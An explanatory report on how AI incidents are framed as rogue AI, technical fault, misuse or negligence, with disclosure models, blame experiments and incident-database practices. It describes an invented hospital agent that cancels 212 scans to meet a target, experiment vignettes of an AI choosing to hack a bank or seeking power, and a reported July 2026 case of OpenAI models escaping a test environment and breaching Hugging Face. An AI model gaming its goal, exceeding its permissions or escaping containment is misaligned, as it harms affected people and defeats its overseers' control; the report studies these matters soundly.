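# How the framing of AI incidents shapes disclosure and policy

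## AI incidents and the four usual ways of explaining them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If hospital software recommends the wrong dose, the error is an incident if a patient falls ill and a near miss if a nurse spots it in time. The number of recorded events has grown quickly. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) counted more than 1,200 incidents and near misses recorded in the AI Incident Database since its launch in November 2020, including 279 since the start of 2025. The database is a nonprofit archive that depends on press reports.

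The company that built an AI system is often the first to explain an incident, and journalists, regulators and critics then accept, alter or reject its account. Any of them may attribute the incident to an AI that went rogue, a technical fault, a person who misused the tool, or a company that took too little care. Each explanation points to a different culprit and a different remedy. The explanation also affects what the company stands to lose by going public, and therefore whether the public hears about the next incident.

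### What counts as an incident

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) reviews the words that the builders of the AI Incident Database considered for what they were collecting. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out intentional harms, "hazard" and "vulnerability" did not describe events, and "misuse" and "crash" were too specific. That left "incident", which presupposes no particular cause.

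Definitions still differ, mainly over whether harm must actually have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, requires actual harm. Its definition, set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers events that lead directly or indirectly to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Near misses go into a separate category, the "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database counts both as incidents and accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event".

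Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. An archive meant for learning benefits from including near misses, because they expose the same weaknesses without a victim. A legal definition decides who has to report and who may be liable, so widening it puts a burden on somebody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act requires reporting only when harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), is slightly broader. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt. Older fields mostly use broad definitions. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an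 incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors count near misses, and that US transport investigators count some malfunctions that harmed no one.

A near miss has no victim to complain, so unless a law requires disclosure, the company usually decides whether to tell anyone.

### Frames

Communication scholars call the selective telling of an event framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the definition that much later work starts from. A writer frames an event by picking out certain parts of it and making them "more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and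 US support for the other side as the remedy.

Entman also used an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme would "save 200" for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. That fell to 22% when the same outcome was described as "400 people will die".

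Entman noted that a text need not perform all four functions, so a company statement about an AI failure can name a cause without assigning blame. He also cautioned that readers bring their own ideas to a text and may not adopt its frame, so experiments are needed to measure how far wording shifts blame for an AI failure. Entman put as much weight on what a frame omits as on what it includes. Readers who never see a rival explanation have little to compare the first one with.

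### The four frames

In the rogue-AI frame, the AI system itself chose to do wrong, so the natural remedy is to restrain it or get rid of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, warns that such language can prompt calls to punish the system, for instance by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, when the people who control it should answer for what happened. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, called the vocabulary convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility "dissipates" once the public believes the software acts by itself. The Associated Press warned its journalists in September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. But the frame can also work against AI companies, because a legislator who believes AI systems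 can choose to do wrong may reasonably conclude that every developer's systems need restraint, including those of companies that have had no incident.

The fault frame attributes an incident to a bug, a misconfiguration or a procedural error. In this account, nobody meant harm, responsibility is spread thinly across an engineering process, and the remedy is a repair. This explanation is often correct. Hoffmann found that AI failure, a category covering errors, malfunctions and biased output, was the most prominent route to harm in the AI Incident Database.

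Under the misuse frame, an incident happens because someone used the system for a wrong or forbidden purpose. Blame falls on the user, and the remedies are closing accounts, prosecution and tighter safeguards. But McGregor pointed out that if a company's hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, the misuse is also a security incident. The host then bears part of the responsibility.

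The negligence frame holds that the developer or operator failed to take the care it owed. Under this frame, the remedy is compensation, fines or compulsory precautions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, has taken this view. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson described humanlike language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued in September 2026 that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" But rejecting the rogue-AI frame does not guarantee that someone is legally responsible. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking statutes extend poorly to AI agents. The main statute requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally,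 and when an agent breaks into one without anyone having planned it, there may be no such person.

Hoffmann's own classification has six mechanisms of harm. People intend the harm in three of them: systems built to do damage, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The harm is unintended in the other three: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and working systems put in the wrong setting. Negligence and recklessness lie on a spectrum between the two groups. None of the six involves an AI system that intends harm, so the rogue-AI frame has no obvious place in the scheme.

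Even a reporting form can require submitters to frame an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template, which has seven mandatory questions. One is how the AI system relates to the incident, and the options include direct cause, human error, intentional misuse and failure to comply with the law. Submitters may tick several, which is sensible.

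### One event, four accounts

In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision, to shorten its waiting list for scans. A manager tells it to get the list under 1,000 by Monday, "whatever it takes." Over the weekend the agent cancels 212 appointments. The list gets shorter, but two patients receive their diagnoses late.

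The agent's account had permission to cancel bookings, although the job did not require it. The developer's terms of use require hospitals to have a person check the agent's actions, but nobody did. In the developer's own tests before release, the model took comparable shortcuts in 3 out of 100 runs, and the developer released it anyway.

| Frame | A possible account | Who answers for it | What should follow |
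|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue-AI | An AI agent turned on the patients it was meant to help and cancelled 212 scans to hit its target. | The agent | Withdraw the model; restrict autonomous AI |
| Fault | A permissions error let a scheduling tool cancel 212 scans. Engineers have corrected the setting. | Nobody in particular | Check other permissions |
| Misuse | A manager ran the agent unsupervised, against the terms of use, and told it to do whatever it took. | The manager and the hospital | Suspend access; retrain staff |
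| Negligence | The developer knew from its own tests that the model took such shortcuts, and sold it to hospitals regardless. | The developer | Compensation; compulsory testing |

The accounts all draw on the same facts but leave out different ones. The fault account omits the manager and the test results, while the negligence account omits the terms of use. Apart from "turned on", the table contains hardly any phrase that a lawyer could call false.

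The four explanations are not necessarily equally good. Entman was doubtful about ranking frames on political questions, because contending groups would first have to agree on which was the most accurate, fair and complete. With an incident, at least the causal part can be checked. If the logs showed that the manager had expressly forbidden cancellations, the rogue-AI account would look stronger and the misuse account weaker. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to calling recent behaviour by AI agents "rogue" because, in Higgins's reading, it was unexpected but not restricted. If the tests before release had found nothing, the negligence account would lose its best evidence against the developer.

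Another check is whether the proposed remedy would have prevented the harm. Removing the permission would have stopped these cancellations, but the agent might still have shortened the list another way, such as by marking patients as already scanned. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal goal of a task in a way its designers did not intend. It is one form of misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers did not intend, and it fits awkwardly into all four frames. Ferguson's comparison with a tool assumes that someone told the tool to do what it did, but nobody told the hospital's agent to cancel anything. A description that avoids humanlike language by leaving out the agent's unplanned choice of method would omit the fact that an engineer most needs.

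Real incidents are harder to judge than invented ones, partly because several of Hoffmann's mechanisms can operate at once and partly because the developer holds most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse causes or hold the developer to account when reports stay inside the company. Hoffmann had the same problem, because telling deliberate harm from an unintended side effect would have required knowing how companies made their decisions. Hoffmann therefore treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This rule is fair for a researcher, but it gives companies that reveal little the benefit of the doubt.

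### When a company discloses

Voluntary disclosure is the publication of an incident that no law required the company to reveal. A very simple model is enough to show where framing enters the decision. Let *D* be the cost the company expects if it discloses, *p* the chance that the event comes out anyway, and *E* the cost of exposure after a period of silence. The company discloses when

*D* < *p* × *E*.

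*D* covers lost customers, lawsuits and regulators' attention. *E* covers the same things plus the damage from hiding the event, so it is normally larger.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A company that discloses an incident loses 40 if the press adopts the rogue-AI frame and 15 if it adopts the fault frame. If the company stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing 100, which is an expected loss of 20. It therefore discloses if it is certain the press will adopt the fault frame, because 15 is less than 20, and stays silent if it is certain of the rogue-AI frame.

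Usually the company can't be certain which frame will prevail. If it gives the fault frame a probability *q*, its expected cost of disclosure is 15*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 − 25*q*. When *q* is 0.8, this equals 20, the cost of not disclosing. The company therefore discloses only if it thinks the fault frame has at least an 80% chance of prevailing (in the model, the company discloses when the two costs are equal).

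If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, the expected loss from silence is 50, more than the loss from disclosure under either frame, so the company discloses whatever coverage it expects. With these figures, the frame affects the decision only when the chance of exposure is between 15% and 40%. Below that range, the company stays silent even if it is sure of sympathetic coverage. A near miss that only a handful of employees saw probably has so low a chance of exposure that gentler headlines would not lead the company to disclose it.

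If a company expects disclosure to cost 60 under the negligence frame, it will keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. So the frame that best assigns responsibility to people may also be the one that most discourages them from coming forward. McGregor described a version of this problem in which the records of accidents and malfunctions that companies need to improve their products are also evidence in product-liability cases. But a public that thinks in terms of negligence will also punish concealment more, which raises *E* and pushes companies toward disclosure.

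Companies can also influence *q*. Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, the companies' responses and the resulting coverage, and found that several standard crisis-response strategies can be effective. A company's first statement is therefore partly an attempt to influence the frame, and the company has a reason to offer the fault frame whether or not it is the most accurate one.

The model leaves out at least four things, the first of which is legal duty. Even at a 20% chance of exposure, a fine of 120 for concealment would make disclosure cheaper than silence under both original frames, because it would raise the cost of exposure to 220 and the expected cost of silence to 44. But few events fall under such a duty. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, described existing obligations as narrow and fragmented, and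 judged that as of May 2026 the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide were outside any incident-reporting framework.

The calculation also leaves out conscience and the conduct of rivals. Some people will disclose because they think others ought to know, regardless of the result. When competitors publish their incidents, another disclosure attracts less notice and silence looks worse, whereas the first company to disclose in a silent industry gets all the attention.

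An impressive failure can also be good publicity. The model treats the rogue-AI frame as expensive for companies, but some critics think the opposite. *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) argued that hype about AI's unprecedented power produces the kind of awe that attracts funding. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) reported an investigation's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, had hyped rogue-AI scares while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford. If the awe were worth 30 to a company, the rogue-AI frame would cost it a net 10, less than the 15 of the fault frame. Outsiders can rarely prove that a company hyped an incident for this reason. The benefit and the cost can also come from different audiences, since a story that impresses investors may alarm legislators.

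## What experiments show about wording, blame and public fear

A frame can drive away a company's customers or attract investors only if readers respond to it. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure that response, usually by giving people short stories about AI systems and asking who deserves the blame. An ideal experiment on framing would keep the incident the same and change only the description. Most of these experiments change the incident too, so they are better evidence of how people judge different events than of how they react to different descriptions of the same event.

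### Humanlike wording

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein et al., 2020) discusses *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that some people credited entirely to an algorithm although many humans had contributed to it. Epstein and colleagues described an art-making AI to participants as either a tool or something closer to a humanlike agent, then asked how responsible the people around it were. The humanlike description led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist.

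This result is some evidence against Ahmed's view that human responsibility dissipates when the public believes the software acts by itself. In the experiment, responsibility moved from one human to another. If the same happened with the hospital whose AI agent cancelled 212 scans, a rogue-AI headline would shift blame from the manager to the developer. But the experiment was about credit for a portrait, and people may assign blame for an injury differently.

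A larger and more recent test of humanlike wording found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed 815 responses from people in the United States. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory text about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited each text into two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, and gave their views on loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

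Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The exception, a question about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

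The pooled results are stronger evidence than the results for chatbots alone, where only seven of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect. The inconclusive outcomes included opinions about the AI system's own responsibility and the loss of human control, the two that a rogue-AI headline seems most likely to shift. The texts were also general explainers, and the questions about responsibility concerned unrelated scenarios. Someone who reads the word "rogue" in a report of a particular break-in is in a position closer to that of Epstein's participants. A direct test, which neither experiment ran, would give each of the four accounts of the cancelled scans to a different group of readers and ask who should be held responsible for the cancellations.

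### Who chose to do wrong

Changing the facts of a story shifts blame a great deal. The experiments closest to the four frames are in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five studies of British and American participants recruited online. All of them read about a fictional hack that cost a bank and its customers millions of dollars. In the baseline story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack the accounts. This is specification gaming, a form of misalignment. In another version, Brown orders the hack, which makes it misuse. In a third, the AI starts to seek power and picks both the goal and the method. Two more versions swap the roles, so that the AI gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking.

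Participants rated how much each party was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the average scores:

| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asked for money; the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI sought power and chose to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI ordered Brown to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
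| The AI asked for money; Brown chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

The gaps in blame between the AI and the user were large. In a first run of the baseline story with 50 people, the gap was 0.66 standard deviations, and in the misuse story it was 0.96 in the opposite direction. People put more blame on the party that chose the crime when only one did, and on the human when both went along with it.

The second and third rows differ by a single point. An AI system that hacked a bank to gain influence attracted no more blame than one that took a vague request too far. Participants seem to have cared about who picked the criminal method and very little about the machine's motive, so the most lurid rogue-AI story may add nothing to the blame, though it may add to the fear, which this experiment did not measure. The fourth story contained the phrase "rogue AI system", yet readers put most of the blame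 on Brown. That isn't a clean test of the phrase, because the events also differed.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that built the AI, which is missing from these five stories. In one version, the developer found in its own tests that the system could attack banks effectively, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a strong causal role in both versions and hardly distinguished between the two failings. When Brown had ordered the hack, they thought the developer was better placed than anyone else to foresee it.

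Adding a negligent developer to the story lowered the blame ratings for the user and left those for the AI largely unchanged. This fits Entman's point about omissions. Readers who hear only about a user and an AI will divide the blame between them, so a company that keeps its test results out of the story avoids blame that people readily assign once they know the results. The finding also suggests that one reader can hold both the rogue-AI and negligence frames, since a person who blames the AI can blame its developer too.

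The last of the five studies comes closest to testing how description affects blame. The researchers split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the version where Brown had asked only for money, his average blame score fell from 50 to 28, even though his actions were the same. The fuller technical account apparently reduced the blame he received, and a company's incident report that describes components in great detail may have a similar effect.

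### When the AI cannot be a defendant

Courts do not allow juries to assign fault to software, so any blame people place on it must fall on someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, including a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers the system to users). The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

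About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data, writing that it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company. Participants who thought their everyday AI systems could plan or feel were only slightly more likely to blame the AI, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

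When the AI was removed from the division of blame, its share often went to someone other than the deployer. In the manuscript case, three jurors had initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's full 15 points to the deployer. Another increased the remaining shares proportionally, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, leaving the deployer with less blame than before.

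The rate of this "leakage" depends on how much of the AI's share of blame the deployer should have absorbed. If the deployer should take all of it, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure seems the fairer measure of bias in the company's favour, because American courts also usually redistribute the share of a party that can't pay in proportion to the others' shares. Even that figure may include some jurors who would have changed their answers anyway, since the experiment did not randomly assign some jurors to answer twice with the AI still on the list.

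This gives a company's lawyers a reason to favor the rogue-AI frame. If jurors first hear that the machine did it and then learn that the machine cannot be liable, they may not shift all of the blame back to the company. Other findings point the opposite way. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite research in which real jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

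Experiments give no general answer on whether people blame machines more than humans. Nguyen and colleagues note that experiments on driving disagree. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, while a later experiment by Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in all the situations it covered. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a workplace experiment in which participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. The researchers had predicted this result but thought it noteworthy because earlier studies had found people quick to blame AI when given the chance.

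*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged people who had produced harmful text with a standard language model, with a model adapted to the person's own writing, or with no AI. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using either kind of model.

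### Fear without blame

Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people a different packet, containing published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change and are a poor guide to its size. The readers also described a chatbot conversation in more humanlike terms.

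Yet the same readers did not noticeably change how they ranked users and developers for responsibility, and the evidence favoured no shift by factors of 4.8 and 3.3. In the bank stories, however, participants' blame depended heavily on who had done what. Fear and blame may therefore depend on different parts of a news story, and a frightening article could increase support for regulation without making readers angrier at a particular company. Support for this conclusion is thin, because this part of the experiment had only one group of 97 people and no comparison group.

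*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a shift in the same direction among a Harvard audience surveyed before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. This audience is hardly typical of the public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event, and a survey taken on the day cannot show whether the change lasted.

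In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, discussed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stories about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against critics' worry that such stories distract individual readers from harms already happening. The overview adds that the experiment leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

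Existential risk has not dominated news coverage of AI either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common category, and existential risks came fifth of six, ahead only of environmental ones. Their companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. So an American reader's usual news source may favour one frame before any incident occurs. Both samples leave out many articles behind paywalls and end well before the July 2026 headlines about OpenAI's models and the breach at Hugging Face,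 a company that hosts AI models.

AI professionals themselves have not agreed on how to frame AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of people who work in AI. It found continuing disputes over whether an AI system is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind", and listed assigning responsibility as one of four problems that people use frames to manage.

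Surveys give a wider view of public opinion, but most cannot identify its causes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. It found that people tend to support AI that assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust AI that replaces it or threatens civil liberties. A frame that works for a diagnostic tool may therefore fail for a surveillance system. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans, using scenarios drawn from publicly reported failures and asking who should address them.

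### Crisis types and early confession

Research on corporate crises predates research on AI incidents and offers an explanation of why framing matters to a company. According to situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, the damage to an organisation's reputation depends on how much responsibility the public attributes to it. The theory groups crises into three clusters, which Schneider, Boman and Akin (2021) used in an experiment on how crisis stories spread through social networks. In a victim crisis, such as product tampering by an unknown outsider, the organisation is also harmed, and people attribute little responsibility to it. They attribute somewhat more in an accidental crisis, such as a technical error, and the most in a preventable crisis, such as deliberate misconduct. Under the theory, an organisation should match its response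 to the type of crisis. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) reports that much of the research on the theory examines how attributed responsibility affects reputation and how well a matched response protects it.

Three of the four frames fit this scheme easily. A company that blames misuse is claiming a victim crisis, a company that blames a fault is claiming an accident, and critics who allege negligence are describing a preventable crisis. The rogue-AI frame doesn't clearly fit any one category. A developer might present itself as the victim of a model that surprised everyone, but the model is its own product. In the bank experiments, people held the developer strongly responsible once they learned it had skipped its tests or ignored the results, so the public can probably come to see a rogue-AI incident as a preventable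 crisis as soon as a reporter asks about testing.

Timing also matters. Revealing bad news before anyone else does is called "stealing thunder". An evidence review from the Institute for Public Relations lists being first to report a crisis among the practices with consistent support. Experiments have found that it can help defendants in mock trials as well as companies.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, studied what a confession should contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician named Brian whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from Brian. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was confessing, how his team's "extensive investigation" had found the donation, or both.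 Across this and five supplementary experiments, some about a doctor, either explanation made the confessor seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert.

The added explanations contained no substantive new facts about the offence. An AI company could similarly gain trust while revealing little about an incident by describing at length its commitment to openness and the monitoring that caught its model. Earlier experiments found that detail about the wrongdoing also helps, so a company could provide both. But plaintiffs want detail about the wrongdoing, and companies may not have it in the first days anyway.

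The benefit may also be fragile. Students rated on a nine-point scale whether somebody other than Brian had revealed the misconduct. Those who had read his plain confession gave an average of 5.4, and those who had read the committee's version gave 6.8. If readers of a single short passage are that unsure who came forward, people who follow an incident through a week of headlines may not notice at all. Suspicion is another problem. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, and critics of AI companies tell the public that almost every safety announcement is meant to persuade. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere.

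### From survey answers to decisions

In stealing-thunder experiments, the bad news always comes out, either because the company confesses or because somebody else exposes it. A real company can also stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. In the terms of the earlier model, the experiments compare *D*, the company's loss from disclosing, with *E*, its loss from being exposed, but they don't measure *p*, the chance of exposure.

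If a better-written confession reduced the company's loss from disclosing under the negligence frame from 60 to 45, the company in that model would disclose at a 45% chance of exposure instead of 60%. It would still stay silent about a near miss with a 10% chance of becoming public, even though every audience in the experiment would prefer the company that disclosed first.

Companies also face a different kind of risk from Brian's. Students rated his honesty, but a company can be sued, and a confession that makes it look trustworthy to readers can still be used as evidence against it. *How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between a company's lawyers and its crisis team, and notes that organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear the legal and social consequences of speaking.

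None of the experiments described here measures disclosure. Their participants are readers and mock jurors, who don't have to decide whether to reveal an incident that might otherwise stay hidden. The experiments can help to estimate how much a frame would harm a company, but not how much that harm changes what the company publishes. To measure that, a researcher would need a list of the incidents companies knew about to compare with the ones they revealed, and outsiders seldom have one.

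*Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest in the QAnon Conspiracy Theory* provides field evidence linking earlier official information about the virus with less interest in QAnon. The finding is an association, and it concerns governments warning people about a virus rather than admitting fault.

Applying these findings to legislators is just as uncertain. A legislator hears about an incident repeatedly, from lobbyists, constituents, colleagues and the news, whereas most of these participants read one text once. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that humanlike language could have a larger effect over time, and that even a small effect could matter if it shapes high-stakes decisions. One committee chair who takes a rogue-AI story seriously can also schedule a hearing, whatever the average member thinks, and finding no average effect among 815 readers does not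 rule that out.

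## How incident databases inherit the wording of the news

Two of the most popular AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, take most of their material from news reports. A reporter's choice of words can shape how a database records and categorizes an incident, and then the statistics compiled from those records. A legislator who hears an alarming story about AI may consult those statistics to learn how often such incidents happen, without seeing any connection to journalism.

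### How a story becomes a record

To start the AI Incident Database, a research assistant took keywords from links that other people had collected, searched Google for related stories and read the promising ones on the first three pages of results. The database's builders describe the collection on its history page as representative of "public incidents", not of all known ones.

Anyone can now submit a news story, court filing or other public document through a web form, and human editors review it. Most submitters send only one report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful had sent hundreds each, and that the most active were current or former editors. One said they stopped searching for more articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

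*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules. A "report" is a source document, and an "incident" is the editors' own short account of what happened. An event qualifies if it involves a harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without an AI system. Editors add later articles about the same event, or a lawsuit over it, to the existing record. They use "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are uncertain, and leave out clickbait, rhetorical framing and guesses about motive.

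A near miss counts only when something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors also normally exclude errors that occur only in a company's tests. These limits are sensible for an archive of public events, but they exclude many near misses that only a company's staff would know about.

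The OECD's monitor, public since 2023, leaves nearly all of this work to software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event is recorded as a hazard, even if it was first classified as an incident. Whether an event is recorded as an incident can therefore depend on how many outlets report actual harm.

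Another OpenAI model writes the title, the summary and details such as severity. It works from three articles, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model writes these fields when the event enters the monitor, so they reflect the first few days of coverage. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI's models therefore also write the titles for news about OpenAI, which looks like a conflict of interest, although their titles for the breach at Hugging Face were unflattering to the company.

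The OECD's monitor is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, and by the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1,618. New records are arriving faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 for August to October 2025, the next roundup (2026) covers 108 for the following three months, and the one for May to July 2026 covers 148. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026, but the OECD noted that they had fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor's rate of growth is uncertain because its methodology page gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

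### One breach in three records

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July in a post about how the two companies were working together. On 24 July, Forlini (2026) described the event as a decision by the models in the Fortune article *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. The OECD's monitor has two records of the event, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). The AI Incident Database (2026) has one, with 12 reports attached.

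| Account | Title or wording | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" | Two companies |
| Forlini, 24 July | Models "autonomously decided to hack another company" | The models |
| OECD, 21 July | "OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face in Unprecedented Cyber Incident" | The models |
| OECD, 26 July | "Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears" | A rogue AI system |
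| AI Incident Database, 22 July | "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation" | OpenAI's models |

The word "rogue" entered the OECD's title when a language model summarised the news coverage. "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, presumably came from one of the articles. Both words now appear on the website of an intergovernmental organisation, above a notice that the information does not represent its official views.

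Yet the explanation under the "rogue" title classifies the breach as "misuse and malfunction", which belongs to two other frames, and the summary names nobody who misused anything. The OECD's other record refers only to a "malfunction during testing". A researcher would find a rogue AI when sorting these records by title, but a fault and perhaps a misuse when sorting them by cause.

The OECD's monitor also counts the breach twice, possibly because the two records are five days apart and the monitor has a four-day limit. One record dates the breach to 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced it. Editors at the AI Incident Database inferred a date of 11 July from Hugging Face's statement about the weekend before its 16 July disclosure. Anyone measuring how quickly OpenAI went public would get ten days using the editors' date and minus one day using the OECD's.

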